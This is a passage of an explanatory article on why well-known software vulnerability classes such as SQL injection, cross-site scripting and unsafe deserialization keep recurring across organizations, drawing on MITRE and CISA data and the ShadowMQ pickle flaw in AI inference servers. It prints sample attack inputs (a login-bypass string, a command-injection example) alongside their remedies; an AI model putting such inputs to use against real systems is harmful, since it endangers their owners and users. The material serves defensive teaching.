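# Why Known Software Vulnerabilities Keep Recurring Across Organizations, and What This Means for AI Safety Lessons

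## What is a vulnerability class, and how do the best-known ones work?

A software vulnerability is a flaw that lets an outsider make a program do something its makers never intended, such as handing over other people's records or running the outsider's commands. New ones turn up every day, but many repeat known mistakes in new products. Programmers have had public descriptions of SQL injection since 1998 and of cross-site scripting since 2000. Both descriptions included the remedy, but companies still ship products with these flaws.

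Known fixes fail to spread from one company to another partly for technical reasons and partly because of money, institutional memory and law. This matters for AI too, because several labs build similar models, and a safety failure that one lab already understands could still happen at another.

### Vulnerability, weakness and class

If a stranger can log in to a website without a password by typing an apostrophe and two hyphens after someone's name, the website has a vulnerability, which is an exploitable flaw in a specific product. The underlying kind of mistake is called a weakness. In this example, the programmer pasted a visitor's text into a database command. Another site, written in a different programming language, can have the same weakness and therefore its own vulnerability. All the vulnerabilities that come from one weakness form a vulnerability class. This class is called SQL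 injection, after SQL, the language programs use to send commands to databases.

MITRE, the American non-profit that maintains the main public catalogues in this field, makes the same distinction. Its *CWE Glossary* defines a weakness as a condition that could contribute to vulnerabilities under certain circumstances, and a vulnerability as something that results from a weakness and can be exploited to do harm. A weakness can therefore remain in a program for years without causing harm, for instance because no outsider can reach that part of the code.

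CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) numbers individual vulnerabilities, and CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) catalogues types of weakness. OpenSSF's *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)* explains that a particular flaw in a particular product receives a CVE number once it is public. If the login form belonged to a product on sale, its flaw would get its own CVE number, and the record would point to CWE-89, the entry for all SQL injection flaws. (CWE also uses "class" for one of its levels of abstraction, and SQL injection sits one level below that. The ordinary phrase "vulnerability class" doesn't refer to those levels.) CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, keeps a separate Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, which lists the CVE entries that attackers are known to have used.

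### SQL injection

To check a login, the program has to ask the database whether any row matches the name and password. The careless way to do this is concatenation, which just means gluing pieces of text together:

```
query = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name
        + "' AND password = '" + password + "'"
```

If Alice types `alice` and `wonder7`, the database receives this, and the program lets her in if a row comes back:

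```
SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = 'alice' AND password = 'wonder7'
```

Now an attacker types `alice' --` as the name and any nonsense as the password:

```
SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = 'alice' --' AND password = 'zzz'
```

The apostrophe closes the name early. On most database servers, the two hyphens turn the rest of the line into a comment, which removes the password test, so the query returns Alice's row and the attacker is logged in as Alice. Where comments don't work this way, the attacker can enter `alice' OR 'a'='a` instead. SQL evaluates AND before OR, so Alice's row satisfies the condition whatever the password. Attackers can do worse than log in as someone else. MITRE's *CWE-89* includes an example input that deletes a whole table on servers that accept several commands at once, and another that runs an operating system command through a built-in feature of Microsoft's database.

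Banning apostrophes looks like the obvious fix, but then Mr O'Reilly can't log in, and if the program silently strips the character it records the wrong name. MITRE regards lists of forbidden characters as full of loopholes anyway. A number in an SQL command needs no quotation marks, for example, so an attacker who targets a numeric field needs no apostrophe to break out. What works much better is to send the command and the values separately:

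```
query = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ? AND password = ?"
run(query, name, password)
```

This is a parameterized query. The programmer writes the command in advance, with question marks as placeholders for values that the database compares with its rows but never parses as SQL. The database treats `alice' --` as a username that nobody has, and a user named O'Reilly can log in. The protection fails if visitors' text becomes part of the command itself. A stored procedure, which is a query kept inside the database, also accepts parameters, but it is still vulnerable to SQL injection if its author concatenates them into a new command.

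### Cross-site scripting

Suppose the login fails and the site tries to be helpful. It prints "No account for" and then whatever name the visitor typed, and it builds the page by the same gluing:

```
"<p>No account for " + name + "</p>"
```

A web page mixes text with markup, and the browser uses characters such as `<` to tell them apart. If a name inserted into the page is `<script>...</script>`, the browser runs whatever is between the tags.

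The attacker puts a script into a link to the genuine site and persuades someone else to click on it. The site copies the script into its reply, and the victim's browser runs it with all the privileges of a page from that site. CERT/CC's *CERT Advisory CA-2000-02* (2000), from the computer emergency centre at Carnegie Mellon University, describes how such a script can read what the victim enters in a form and send it to the attacker. An encrypted connection doesn't prevent this, because the script arrives inside the legitimate traffic. On a discussion board, the attacker can post the script as a message instead of using a link.

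The defence is output escaping, in which the program replaces each special character with a harmless equivalent just before printing the text. For example, `<` becomes `&lt;`, which the browser displays as `<` but doesn't treat as the start of a tag. The right replacement depends on where in the page the text appears. A web address can itself carry a script, so escaping `<` is not enough when visitors can supply an image's address. CERT/CC also warned that a site that filters the usual characters but doesn't declare its character set can leave some users exposed. Anyone who escapes by hand has to get this right everywhere the program prints something.

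### Unsafe deserialization

After a login, many sites give the browser a token so that the visitor doesn't have to type the password again. Inside the program, the session is an object, which combines data with the code that operates on it. Serialization converts the object into a string of bytes that the site can send as the token, and deserialization rebuilds the object when the browser sends the token back.

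Some object formats let the data specify how the object should be rebuilt. The example in MITRE's *CWE-502* uses pickle, the serialization tool included with Python. The server unpickles a login token before checking its signature, so an attacker can send a pickle whose rebuilding instructions start a command shell before the check runs.

Java, the language of much business software, had the same problem in a less direct form. Java programmers usually convert a rebuilt object to the type they expect, and they assumed that this would reject unexpected objects. Eckenfels and Gregory, writing for the Apache Commons project, whose library featured in the attacks, pointed out that a lot of code runs before the type check. An attacker can send data that names classes already on the server, arranged so that each one's rebuilding routine calls the next, until the last runs a command or, with some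 classes, loads code supplied by the attacker. Researchers call this a gadget chain. *Deserialize My Shorts* (Frohoff and Lawrence, 2016) notes that the classes only have to be available to the application, even if it never uses them. Removing known gadgets therefore helps little, because other libraries add new ones.

The sound fix is to stop accepting objects from untrusted sources. The token can instead contain plain data, such as `{"user": "alice"}`, which the program uses to fill in a new object after checking the signature. Switching to a readable format isn't enough by itself, because some software rebuilds objects from those formats too. Frohoff and Lawrence list JSON and XML among the formats involved in a series of such flaws in Ruby on Rails, a popular web framework.

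### What the three have in common

In each case, a machine interprets somebody's data as code. *Safe Coding* (Kern, 2025) traces injection flaws in general to this pattern. A program passes outside input to a function that parses text by its own rules, so whoever wrote the input can influence the parsing. Such a function is safe to call only if a certain requirement is met, which Kern, a security engineer at Google, calls a safety precondition. For a database's query function, the requirement is that nothing untrusted has entered the command. The programmer usually has to ensure this, sometimes for text that comes from a distant part of the program. Deserialization also fits the description fairly well, with bytes in place of text and class names in place of SQL keywords, though Kern doesn't list it among the injection flaws.

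The point of interpretation can lie far from the mistake. With SQL injection it is in the database server, and with cross-site scripting it is in another person's browser. All three remedies work by keeping data and code apart, so nobody has to recognise an attack. (Some companies now go further and have the compiler reject queries that contain untrusted text.)

### How long the remedies have existed

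rain.forest.puppy's *NT Web Technology Vulnerabilities*, published in the hacker magazine *Phrack* on 25 December 1998, was the first public description of SQL injection. Lucideus' *An Introduction to CWE-89* (2018) identifies the writer as Jeff Forristal. Forristal showed how to add extra commands to a web page's database query, and reported that Microsoft had told a colleague of his that this was not a problem. One of the Microsoft page formats he examined already doubled every apostrophe, but he got around this by using a telephone number field, which was numeric and so had no quotation marks to escape from. He thought the best defence was to keep raw SQL out of web applications and pass the user's input to stored procedures "as parameters". The core of the standard defence has therefore been in print for almost twenty-eight years. Thirteen months after the article, *How I hacked PacketStorm*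 (rain forest puppy, 2000) described how he broke into a well-known security site through SQL injection in its forum software.

A group of Microsoft engineers chose the name "cross-site scripting" in January 2000 over candidates such as "Unauthorized Site Scripting", according to Microsoft's *Happy 10th birthday Cross-Site Scripting!* (2009). The CERT advisory of 2 February already told developers to encode or filter what their pages print. The danger was known before then, and according to the advisory, discussion sites had "long guarded" against scripts in messages. On the Bugtraq mailing list that week, Slemko (2000) quoted a post by Tim Hollebeek, who called it a misconception that the problem was new. Hollebeek wrote that experts had known of it for a long time, but the people who made websites had mostly not paid attention. The Microsoft post ended with the hope of celebrating the flaw's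 death in 2019.

Unsafe deserialization is harder to date. The weakness entered CWE in July 2006, drawn from a 2005 secure-development guide, and MITRE cites an August 2010 blog post titled "Unserializing user-supplied data, a bad idea". Chris Frohoff and Gabriel Lawrence made it an everyday danger in January 2015, when they demonstrated gadget chains built from common Java libraries at a conference in California and released ysoserial, a tool that generates the hostile data. By their own account, few people noticed until other researchers used the tool on well-known products late that year. Eckenfels and Gregory then gave the standard advice to avoid complex serialization with untrusted parties, but conceded that existing applications had "no easy fix", because some would have to change how their parts communicate.

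### "Unforgivable" vulnerabilities

By 2007 the gap between what the field knew and what companies shipped had a name. Christey (2007), in *Unforgivable Vulnerabilities*, drew on MITRE's experience with more than 25,000 CVE entries and proposed five criteria:

- **Precedence:** many other developers, including prominent vendors, have made the same mistake.
- **Documentation:** books, articles and papers explain the problem.
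- **Obviousness:** the flaw is plain to anyone who considers possible attacks.
- **Attack simplicity:** the most common form of the attack works.
- **Found in five:** five minutes of mostly manual testing or code review would reveal it.

A vulnerability is unforgivable if it meets the precedence and documentation criteria and at least two of the others. Christey's list of thirteen candidates includes one triggered by an apostrophe in the username or password box and another triggered by a script tag there, so the login form above would qualify on both counts.

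Whether a flaw is unforgivable depends on the date and the details of the attack. Christey observes that format string flaws, which let attackers misuse text-formatting functions, were well known in 2007 but so rare in 2001 that nobody could have called them unforgivable then. A cross-site scripting flaw can also be forgivable if exploiting it takes an elaborate trick to get past a solid defence. Unsafe deserialization is not among the thirteen, and by these criteria it was probably forgivable in a Java product in 2014, because attacks took real skill. The ysoserial tool largely removed that excuse by making them easier. Frohoff and Lawrence recount that a colleague at the chip maker Qualcomm ran the tool against systems on the internal network and found undisclosed vulnerabilities in six products.

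Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) later based the test on the defence rather than the attack. *A method to assess 'forgivable' vs 'unforgivable' vulnerabilities* scores each remedy by its cost, how widely it is known and its technical feasibility, and treats a flaw as unforgivable if the remedy is easy. It rates the remedy for deserialization flaws as easy, which seems to conflict with the "no easy fix" of Eckenfels and Gregory. However, the scores assume that developers build the defence in from the start, and the NCSC expects cost and difficulty to rise dramatically for anyone who adds it later. The NCSC also found that most of Christey's thirteen still exist in some form.

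### Three kinds of recurrence

A flaw can come back in different ways, one of which is to return in the same product after a fix. Christey describes this as a regular early phase in a product's life, when a rushed patch protects one input but leaves neighbouring inputs open. In the web application Tendenci, for example, the helpdesk module unpickled untrusted data. The developers issued a fix under a 2020 CVE number, but according to an entry in the vulnerability database GCVE, the fix was incomplete and a user with staff rights could still run code on the server.

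The same kind of flaw may also reappear elsewhere in the same firm. Frohoff and Lawrence's timeline of Java deserialization flaws lists IBM's Cognos reporting software in March 2013 and IBM's WebSphere server in November 2015. There is no record of whether the WebSphere engineers ever heard about the Cognos flaw, but the information would not have had to leave IBM to reach them.

Recurrence across firms is the hardest kind to explain and the most important for the comparison with AI labs. Between late October 2015 and March 2016, the same timeline shows the same weakness at Atlassian, Oracle, IBM, Symantec, Cisco, VMware, McAfee, PayPal and Adobe, among others. These companies shared no management or code review, and often little beyond a programming language and some free libraries. SQL injection had followed a similar pattern in 2008, when attackers compromised a large number of web servers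 with a single string that worked against many different programs.

The 2015 cases are weaker evidence of a failure to learn than they look, because much of that code was probably older than the January talk. They mainly show that many firms had made the same mistake independently and that researchers found the results all at once. Better evidence comes from products that firms develop after the remedy is common knowledge, and SQL injection provides many examples. CISA's *Secure by Design Alert*, issued jointly with the FBI, followed attacks that exploited an SQL injection flaw in a file transfer product and affected thousands of organizations. Both SQL injection and effective remedies for it had been public for about two decades by then.

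## How common are the old flaws today?

Cross-site scripting and SQL injection still rank first and second in MITRE's annual list of software weaknesses, and unsafe deserialization ranks fifteenth (*2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses*, 2025). That edition appeared in December 2025, and MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) listed no newer one as of 26 November 2026.

The ranking is good evidence that the flaws still exist in large numbers, but we can't infer much from it about whether programmers make these mistakes more or less often than they used to. It therefore doesn't prove that the industry has learned nothing.

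### How the ranking works

The 2025 ranking draws on 39,080 CVE records from the year to June 2025. For each weakness, as MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Insights* (2026) explains, MITRE counts the records that have it as a root cause and averages their CVSS scores. CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, rates the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10. MITRE rescales both numbers so that the lowest value in the dataset becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, and then multiplies them:

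```
score = 100 × rescaled count × rescaled average severity
```

A weakness with 0.9 for frequency and 0.5 for severity would score 45, while a rarer but more dangerous one with 0.1 and 0.9 would score 9. A very common flaw can therefore lead the ranking even if a typical case does only moderate harm.

MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025) reports over 3,000 more records for cross-site scripting than in the previous edition, and almost 1,000 more for SQL injection. Some of that growth comes from publishers labelling more of their records, since a record counts towards a weakness only if somebody has labelled it. The share of records labelled by their publisher rose from 53% to 67% in a year, which would raise the number of publisher-labelled records by about a quarter even if the total number of records stayed the same. MITRE also notes that the US National Vulnerability Database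 (NVD), which adds its own labels, supplied fewer in 2024.

The ranks have a similar problem. In earlier editions, MITRE converted specific labels into broader ones from a simplified set of 130 weaknesses, but in 2025 it used the labels as the publishers supplied them. One broad weakness, CWE-269, had 219 records in the new data. It would have had 633 under the old method, probably enough to keep its place in the Top 25.

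SQL injection's rise from third place to second may have the same cause. Out-of-bounds write, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it, fell from second to fifth. In the same edition, two specific kinds of memory overflow entered the list for the first time, at fourteenth and sixteenth. Under the old method, MITRE would probably have counted many of those overflows as out-of-bounds writes. So SQL injection could have gained a place without any change in how often programmers write it.

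### Which weaknesses attackers use

MITRE also applies its formula to the exploited flaws in CISA's KEV catalogue. There were 182 such records for the year to June 2025, compared with 144 in the previous list, according to MITRE (2025). The order in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses* (2026) is quite different from the order in the Top 25:

| Weakness | Rank in Top 25 | Rank among exploited weaknesses | Exploited cases |
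|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | 1 | 10 | 7 |
| SQL injection | 2 | outside top 10 | 4 |
| Out-of-bounds write | 5 | 3 | 12 |
| Use after free | 7 | 2 | 14 |
| OS command injection | 9 | 1 | 20 |
| Unsafe deserialization | 15 | 5 | 11 |
| Missing authentication for a critical function | 21 | 4 | 11 |

(Use after free is a memory error in which a program goes on using memory it has already given back.)

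OS command injection works like SQL injection, except that the attacker's text ends up in a command to the operating system. For example, a router's settings page might let the user test a connection by typing an address, which the program pastes into a `ping` command. If an attacker types `example.com; whoami`, the semicolon ends the first command and the router runs the second one too. With a more useful command than `whoami`, the attacker can often take control of the device.

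Cross-site scripting usually gives an attacker much less, because the script has only the victim's access to one site. In *CISA warns of persistent software flaws in exploits* (Lagonsin, 2026), Sachin Kode of the security company ArmourCode argues that attackers tend to choose flaws that let them run code or take over a whole system. Most of the table fits this pattern. For example, unsafe deserialization, another way to run commands on a server, rises from fifteenth to fifth.

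Severity also affects the order within the exploited list. Cross-site scripting and code injection have seven cases each, but code injection ranks seventh and cross-site scripting ranks tenth, below two weaknesses with six cases. Since the formula and the count are the same for both, cross-site scripting must have a lower average severity.

SQL injection fits this explanation less well, because a single flaw can expose an entire database and sometimes lets the attacker run commands. Perhaps many of the reported flaws are in products that few people use. A CVE record for an obscure plugin counts as much in the Top 25 as one for software that thousands of companies depend on, but attackers have good reason to prefer the widely used software. The exploited list also counts flaws, not victims, so the SQL injection flaw in the file transfer product adds one case to the total even though it affected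 thousands of organizations.

Some of the difference between the lists may come from what defenders can see. MITRE gives the example of cross-site request forgery, in which an attacker tricks a logged-in user's browser into sending a request the user never intended. The request looks valid when it reaches the site, and the trick happens outside the defender's network. This weakness ranks third in the Top 25 but has no recorded cases of exploitation. Cross-site scripting also does its damage in users' browsers, so defenders could be missing cases of that too.

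The KEV catalogue is incomplete. The security intelligence company VulnCheck found evidence of exploitation for 884 vulnerabilities in 2025, while CISA added 245 to its catalogue, according to Gale (2026), in *What CISA's FY2024-2025 Vulnerability Review Means for Runtime Security*. (Gale writes for Oligo, which sells software for blocking attacks on running programs and so benefits from the claim that the catalogue is incomplete.) The counts are also small enough that a few cases can change a weakness's rank. Cross-site scripting ranked tenth among exploited weaknesses with only seven cases, up from twenty-first a year earlier.

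Missed attacks can't explain the whole gap between the lists, though. Cross-site scripting records grew by more than 3,000, so there must be more than 3,000 in total, and fewer than one in 400 is known to have been exploited. Even if the true number of exploited flaws were several times higher, attackers would still be ignoring nearly all the recorded flaws.

### CISA's review of 2024 and 2025

In August 2026 CISA published a review of vulnerabilities from October 2023 to September 2025 (US government fiscal years 2024 and 2025). The review found that most compromises in that period needed no advanced technique, according to *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (Zorz, 2026). Opportunistic criminals scanned the internet for products with known flaws and broke into the ones they found.

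The review's best-known figure is that 41.5% of entries in the KEV catalogue belong to one group of weaknesses, but news reports disagree about which group. Zorz and Gale say it is the "stubborn weaknesses", MITRE's name for types that have been in the Top 25 every year, or nearly every year, since 2019. Lagonsin says it is the weaknesses that experts called "unforgivable" nearly two decades ago, and Kode repeats this.

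"Stubborn" is probably the correct word. Zorz and Gale both report separately that three of today's ten most common weaknesses would have met Christey's 2007 standard for "unforgivable". Lagonsin gives only the 41.5% figure and could easily have merged the two findings.

A weakness is stubborn if it keeps its place in a ranking, whereas Christey's test is whether developers had every reason to know better. A stubborn weakness may still be hard to avoid. Memory errors have stayed near the top for years, and Zorz notes that getting rid of them often means rewriting large programs in another language, which can take years and a lot of money. By contrast, developers can replace a concatenated query with a parameterized one without rewriting the whole product. So the 41.5% doesn't mean that two-fifths of exploited flaws had a cheap and well-known remedy.

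The Top 25 also can't show that the number of flaws has stayed the same, because it always has 25 entries. If every weakness became ten times rarer but kept its average severity, next year's list would have the same weaknesses in much the same order.

CISA's other figures are hard to reconcile with MITRE's. Gale reports that CISA found improper input validation to be the most frequent weakness in both the KEV catalogue and CVE records generally. MITRE ranks it eighteenth, with two exploited cases. The two organizations looked at different periods, and CISA may have used the whole catalogue, but labelling probably also contributes to the difference. "Improper input validation" can describe many injection flaws, so its ranking depends on how precisely people label each record. CISA also names SQL injection as one of the six main drivers of real compromises, although MITRE's list has only four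 cases of it.

Gale also reports that the number of CVE records CISA analysed more than doubled, from 14,234 in fiscal 2024 to 30,517 in fiscal 2025. The increase may mostly reflect which records CISA included, because it must have analysed only a subset. Its two-year total was 44,751, but MITRE had 39,080 records for a single year entirely within that period, which would leave fewer than 6,000 for the other twelve months.

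### Counts and rates

To find out whether developers have improved, one would want to know how many SQL injection flaws they write per application, or per million lines of code. The number of CVE records depends on that rate, but also on several other things:

```
records = amount of software × flaws per unit of software
          × share of flaws found × share of those published
```

Reports of a flaw can rise sharply even as the share of software that has it falls. Suppose a website system has 1,000 plugins, one in ten has an SQL injection flaw, and researchers find and publish a fifth of those flaws. That produces 20 records. Some years later there are 3,000 plugins, one in twenty has the flaw, and researchers publish three-fifths of the flaws, which produces 90 records. The number of reports has more than quadrupled, although a plugin is half as likely to be flawed.

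Most of the other factors have been growing. There is more software every year. Companies such as Wordfence and Patchstack pay researchers who report flaws in plugins for WordPress, the popular website software, and those plugins are often written by one person or a very small team. Paid researchers have an incentive to look for flaws that are quick to find, and MITRE lists ease of detection by scanning tools as one possible reason its two rankings differ. MITRE also suggests that a few publishers that issue many records could shift the totals through their labelling habits, but it did not compare publishers.

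The share of flaws found then rose very quickly in 2026 because of AI. The Next Web (2026) reports that the NVD recorded 45,207 flaws between January and 27 July, close to the record total for all of 2025. Oracle's July update fixed 1,449 vulnerabilities, compared with 309 a year earlier. Microsoft fixed 622 that month, its most ever in one update, and credited AI with the increase.

VulnCheck found that CVE records had risen year on year by 563% for Google's Chrome browser, 157% for Mozilla and 170% for Apache. It attributes the pattern to AI models that help suppliers and researchers find flaws they would otherwise have overlooked. Some of the additional flaws may also come from programmers writing more code with AI. But most of Chrome's were presumably there already, since its engineers are unlikely to have suddenly started making more than six times as many mistakes. A chart of CVE records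 would have shown Chrome as much safer before anyone found those flaws.

AI may also reorder the rankings. *Google: AI Is Changing the Pace and Profile of Vulnerability Discovery* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that flaws found by AI are more likely than others to let an attacker run code remotely. If cross-site scripting loses first place in the next Top 25, it might be because AI tools are finding more flaws of other kinds.

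Exploited flaws might seem a better measure, since they ignore the thousands of reports that no attacker cares about. They did not rise in step with discoveries at first. In late July 2026, Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, reported that attackers had used only about one in a hundred of the flaws found with AI. By the autumn the picture had changed. Google found that exploitation had grown by almost 100%, as Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, reported on 1 October. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counted 324 additions to the KEV catalogue by 27 November, 45% more than its figure of 224 for 2025. (That figure probably covers the same part of the year, since Gale gives 245 for all of 2025.)

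But exploitation depends on how hard attackers work, how quickly customers install fixes, and how carefully developers write code. Of the flaws that CISA added in 2025, 94 had been public since 2024 or earlier, according to SecurityWeek (2026), and the oldest was a Microsoft Office flaw with a CVE number from 2007. When criminals use a flaw that old, it mainly shows that somebody is still running old software, and it isn't evidence that developers are repeating the mistake today.

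Researchers could measure the rate by testing comparable applications the same way every year and recording how many contain each flaw. MITRE's rankings and the KEV catalogue don't do this, and their totals can't be converted into a rate without knowing how much software there was and how thoroughly people searched it. An average rate could also hide large differences between companies. Google, for example, reports rates close to zero for some injection flaws in its own web applications, while the industry's count keeps rising.

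### What the numbers support

Each genuine CVE record describes a real flaw, so the number of these records is a minimum for the number of flaws in use. More searching can make a problem look as if it is growing, but there would not be thousands of genuine cross-site scripting records if developers had stopped writing these flaws. The true total must be higher, because CVE numbers mostly go to products that other people install. A company that builds an SQL injection flaw into its own website may never notice it, and if it does, it will usually fix the flaw without a public record.

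The records are less useful for telling whether companies are repeating the mistake in new code, because they give the date a flaw was published, and the faulty line may be a month or twenty years old. AI tools make this harder to judge because they are good at searching old programs for flaws.

The data are therefore good evidence that old flaws persist across the industry, but they don't show whether the rate is rising or falling. SQL injection may well be rarer per application than it was in 2005, yet the number of cases published each year could still grow because there are far more applications and far more people searching them for flaws.

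## Why do developers keep writing flaws whose fix is known?

A programmer can understand SQL injection well and still write code that allows it, because whether a line is safe often depends on code somewhere else. Kern bases his explanation on this. He calls a database query a risky operation because the programmer has to make sure its safety precondition holds. That's easy enough in a small program, but in a large one, whether the precondition holds may depend on code in another module that somebody else wrote years ago.

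### Conditions that depend on distant code

Kern's example is a function called `getWidgetsBy`, which fetches products from a database. In simplified form it might look like this:

```
function getWidgetsBy(criterion):
    return db.Query("SELECT * FROM widgets WHERE " + criterion)
```

Whoever calls the function supplies `criterion`, a condition written in SQL. Suppose one programmer uses it for a page of red widgets, and a year later a colleague uses it for a search box:

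```
getWidgetsBy("colour = 'red'")
getWidgetsBy("colour = '" + searchBox + "'")
```

The call for red widgets is safe because the programmer wrote every character of the condition. The search box creates an SQL injection flaw because a visitor can type an apostrophe followed by SQL of their own. Both use the same function, so nobody can tell from reading it whether the program is safe. The colleague who adds the search box sees a function that finds widgets, and he can't tell from its name that it pastes his text into a database command.

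In Kern's terms, `getWidgetsBy` has itself become a risky operation, as has any function that passes its own argument to it. To check one query, a reviewer has to trace every path that leads to it, and someone has to repeat the check each time a programmer adds a call. Kern thinks it is unrealistic to expect developers to do this for every risky operation in a big system.

The standard fix, a parameterized query, also wouldn't work here without other changes. A placeholder in the query can stand for a value such as `red`, but here the caller supplies part of the command. The programmer would have to redesign the function, perhaps so that callers pick a column from a fixed list and pass the value separately, and then rewrite all the existing calls.

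*Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety*, by members of Google's security engineering team, describes another form of the same difficulty in cross-site scripting. Suppose a developer is writing a page that displays a customer's name from the database, and has to decide whether to escape it. A colleague's code may have already escaped the name before saving it, in which case escaping it again would make the page display O'Reilly as `O&#39;Reilly`. But if neither the colleague's code nor the developer escapes the name, an attacker's script can run. The developer often can't tell from the page's code whether the name has already been escaped.

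Sometimes a developer causes a flaw without touching the line that contains it. The Google engineers give an example from C++, where programmers have to free memory themselves when they have finished with it. A developer notices that a program never frees some of its memory and adds a statement to do so, but code in another part of the program runs later and still uses that memory. A well-known coding standard for C has a rule against this, "Do not access freed memory". The developer may know the rule well, but the added statement doesn't look like a violation because the code that now breaks the rule is old code written by somebody else.

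Kern also describes a case in which the programmer does check. A C function confirms that two numbers are non-negative, adds them, and uses the sum as a position in a list of 42 items. Before reading the list, it tests whether the sum is negative or too large. But C integers have a maximum, and adding 2 to the largest one normally produces a negative number. The C standard doesn't define what happens in such an overflow, so the compiler may assume that it never occurs. Two non-negative numbers could then never have a negative sum, so the compiler gcc removes the test for a negative sum as redundant. When the overflow does occur, the finished program reads memory more than eight billion bytes away from the list. A reviewer would see a careful function with all its checks in place, unless they remembered this clause of the standard, which lists over 200 kinds of undefined behaviour.

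Even a very reliable programmer will make mistakes given enough chances. The Google engineers describe programs with hundreds or thousands of places where a defect could occur. If a team handles each one correctly 99.9% of the time, and the mistakes are independent, a program with 1,000 such places has a 63% chance of containing at least one flaw, which may be all an attacker needs. At 99%, a program with only 300 such places has a 95% chance.

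### Not knowing, not noticing and not being asked

Distance explains how a programmer can know a rule and not notice that a particular change breaks it. Other programmers don't know the rule, or know it but are working on something else because nobody has asked them to make the code secure.

Kern's account of how companies specify software helps explain the last of these. A specification usually describes what customers should be able to do, such as search for widgets by colour. It seldom lists everything the program must not do, and nobody writes down that a search must not delete the table. The flawed version of the search box still returns red widgets when a customer asks for them, so it meets the specification and passes any tests drawn from it. Testers can add some hostile inputs, though Kern, quoting the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, points out that testing can reveal bugs but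 can't prove there are none.

This makes security unlike most other kinds of quality. Customers would quickly complain if the search box returned the wrong widgets, but they don't notice if it lets a stranger read the whole database, so the programmer gets no sign of the flaw until somebody attacks.

These causes need different remedies. A course can help a programmer who doesn't know that unpickling data can run a command. A security requirement or a reminder on the review form can help a team that knows about the flaw but has been thinking only about features. These remedies are of little use to the colleague who added the search box, because he may already understand SQL injection and want to prevent it but not realize that he is writing SQL.

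These causes overlap. A developer who has been asked to look for injection flaws is more likely to open `getWidgetsBy` and see what it does, and one who knows the danger is more likely to think of asking. But a reminder works only if the developer can find the relevant code, which in a large program can take longer than writing the feature.

### Whether training lowers the number of flaws

Companies have traditionally dealt with these flaws by educating developers and searching for defects after the code is written. *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety*, by Google engineers, concludes that neither approach has proved effective. Some of its evidence is weak because it comes from MITRE's rankings, which can't show whether flaws have become rarer.

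Figures from their own company, Google, are more informative. About ten years before they wrote, Google typically found tens of cross-site scripting flaws a year in each large web application, such as Gmail. It's hard to believe that Google lacked people who understood cross-site scripting or that its developers lacked access to the published advice, so that knowledge wasn't enough to prevent the flaws. The yearly number later fell to the low single digits across all the applications built on new internal frameworks, which use safe abstractions to take the decision away from the individual developer.

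This shows that training was not enough, though it may still have helped, since the old figure might have been hundreds per application without it. To measure the effect, a company would have to train some teams and not others, then count the flaws in comparable code. The Google engineers are arguing from experience rather than from such a trial, and they have spent a decade developing the alternative they recommend.

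Their reasoning suggests that training should work best on flaws like the login form that pastes a name into a query. The whole mistake is on one screen, and a programmer who has seen the attack once will probably recognise it. Training should help much less with the stored customer name, where the programmer needs to know a fact about that particular program rather than a general principle.

According to the Google engineers, reviews and scanning tools catch only a fraction of the defects in code that has already been written, and many of the more thorough tools are too slow to run before new code joins the main program. The many flaws that AI tools found in 2026 suggest that this fraction is growing, but finding more flaws doesn't by itself stop programmers from writing new ones.

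### ShadowMQ

Besides making these mistakes themselves, programmers inherit them from other people's code. A case in AI software that became public in 2025 shows how this can spread a flaw from one organization to another.

Large language models often need several processors or several machines. The software that runs them, called an inference server, divides the work among separate processes that send each other messages. Many inference servers use ZeroMQ, a free messaging library, whose Python version has a convenient function called `recv_pyobj()`. It waits for a message and turns it back into a Python object, roughly like this:

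```
message = socket.recv()
return pickle.loads(message)
```

As with the pickled login token, the data can carry commands. Anyone who can send a message to that socket (the program's connection point on the network) can therefore run commands on the server, unless something else checks who sent the message. A programmer could easily miss this, because the name `recv_pyobj` doesn't mention pickle and so gives no particular reason to look up pickle's dangers. Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* says that documentation rarely warns about such functions either.

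In 2024, Oligo, a company that sells software for detecting attacks on running programs, found the pattern in Llama Stack, Meta's software for building applications on its Llama models. Meta fixed the flaw by switching to JSON, a plain data format. The flaw's CVE record, GCVE's *CVE-2024-50050* (2024), dates from October of that year and includes a CISA assessment that found no exploitation at the time. Oligo's researchers then checked other inference servers and found nearly the same flaw in five. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs* (2025) reported the full set in November 2025.

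| Software | Developer | What the developers did, by November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack | Meta | Replaced pickle with JSON |
| TensorRT-LLM | NVIDIA | Added a check on who sent each message |
| vLLM | Open-source project | Made a newer, unaffected engine the default |
| Max Server | Modular | Replaced pickle with msgpack, another data format |
| SGLang | Open-source project | Made incomplete fixes |
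| Sarathi-Serve | Microsoft (research software) | Left the flaw in place |

Oligo attributes the repeated flaw to developers copying code from one another, sometimes line for line. The clearest evidence is SGLang's vulnerable file, which opens with the comment "Adapted from vLLM". Oligo also reports that Modular borrowed logic from both vLLM and SGLang. It gives no similar evidence for Meta or NVIDIA, whose programmers may have chosen the same convenient function independently, much as many firms had made the same Java mistake before 2015. Oligo's evidence therefore doesn't fully support its closing claim that it all happened because one project copied another.

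The official records also make several of the flaws look less alarming than Oligo's account does. According to GCVE's *CVE-2025-23254* (2025), an attacker needed local access to the server to exploit the flaw in NVIDIA's software. According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-60455* (2025), Modular's flaw affected only users who had turned on an experimental option. Oligo did find thousands of ZeroMQ sockets open to the public internet, some of which clearly belonged to working inference servers. But many programs use ZeroMQ without unpickling what they receive, so the number of open sockets isn't a count of vulnerable machines.

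### Why the fix doesn't follow the copy

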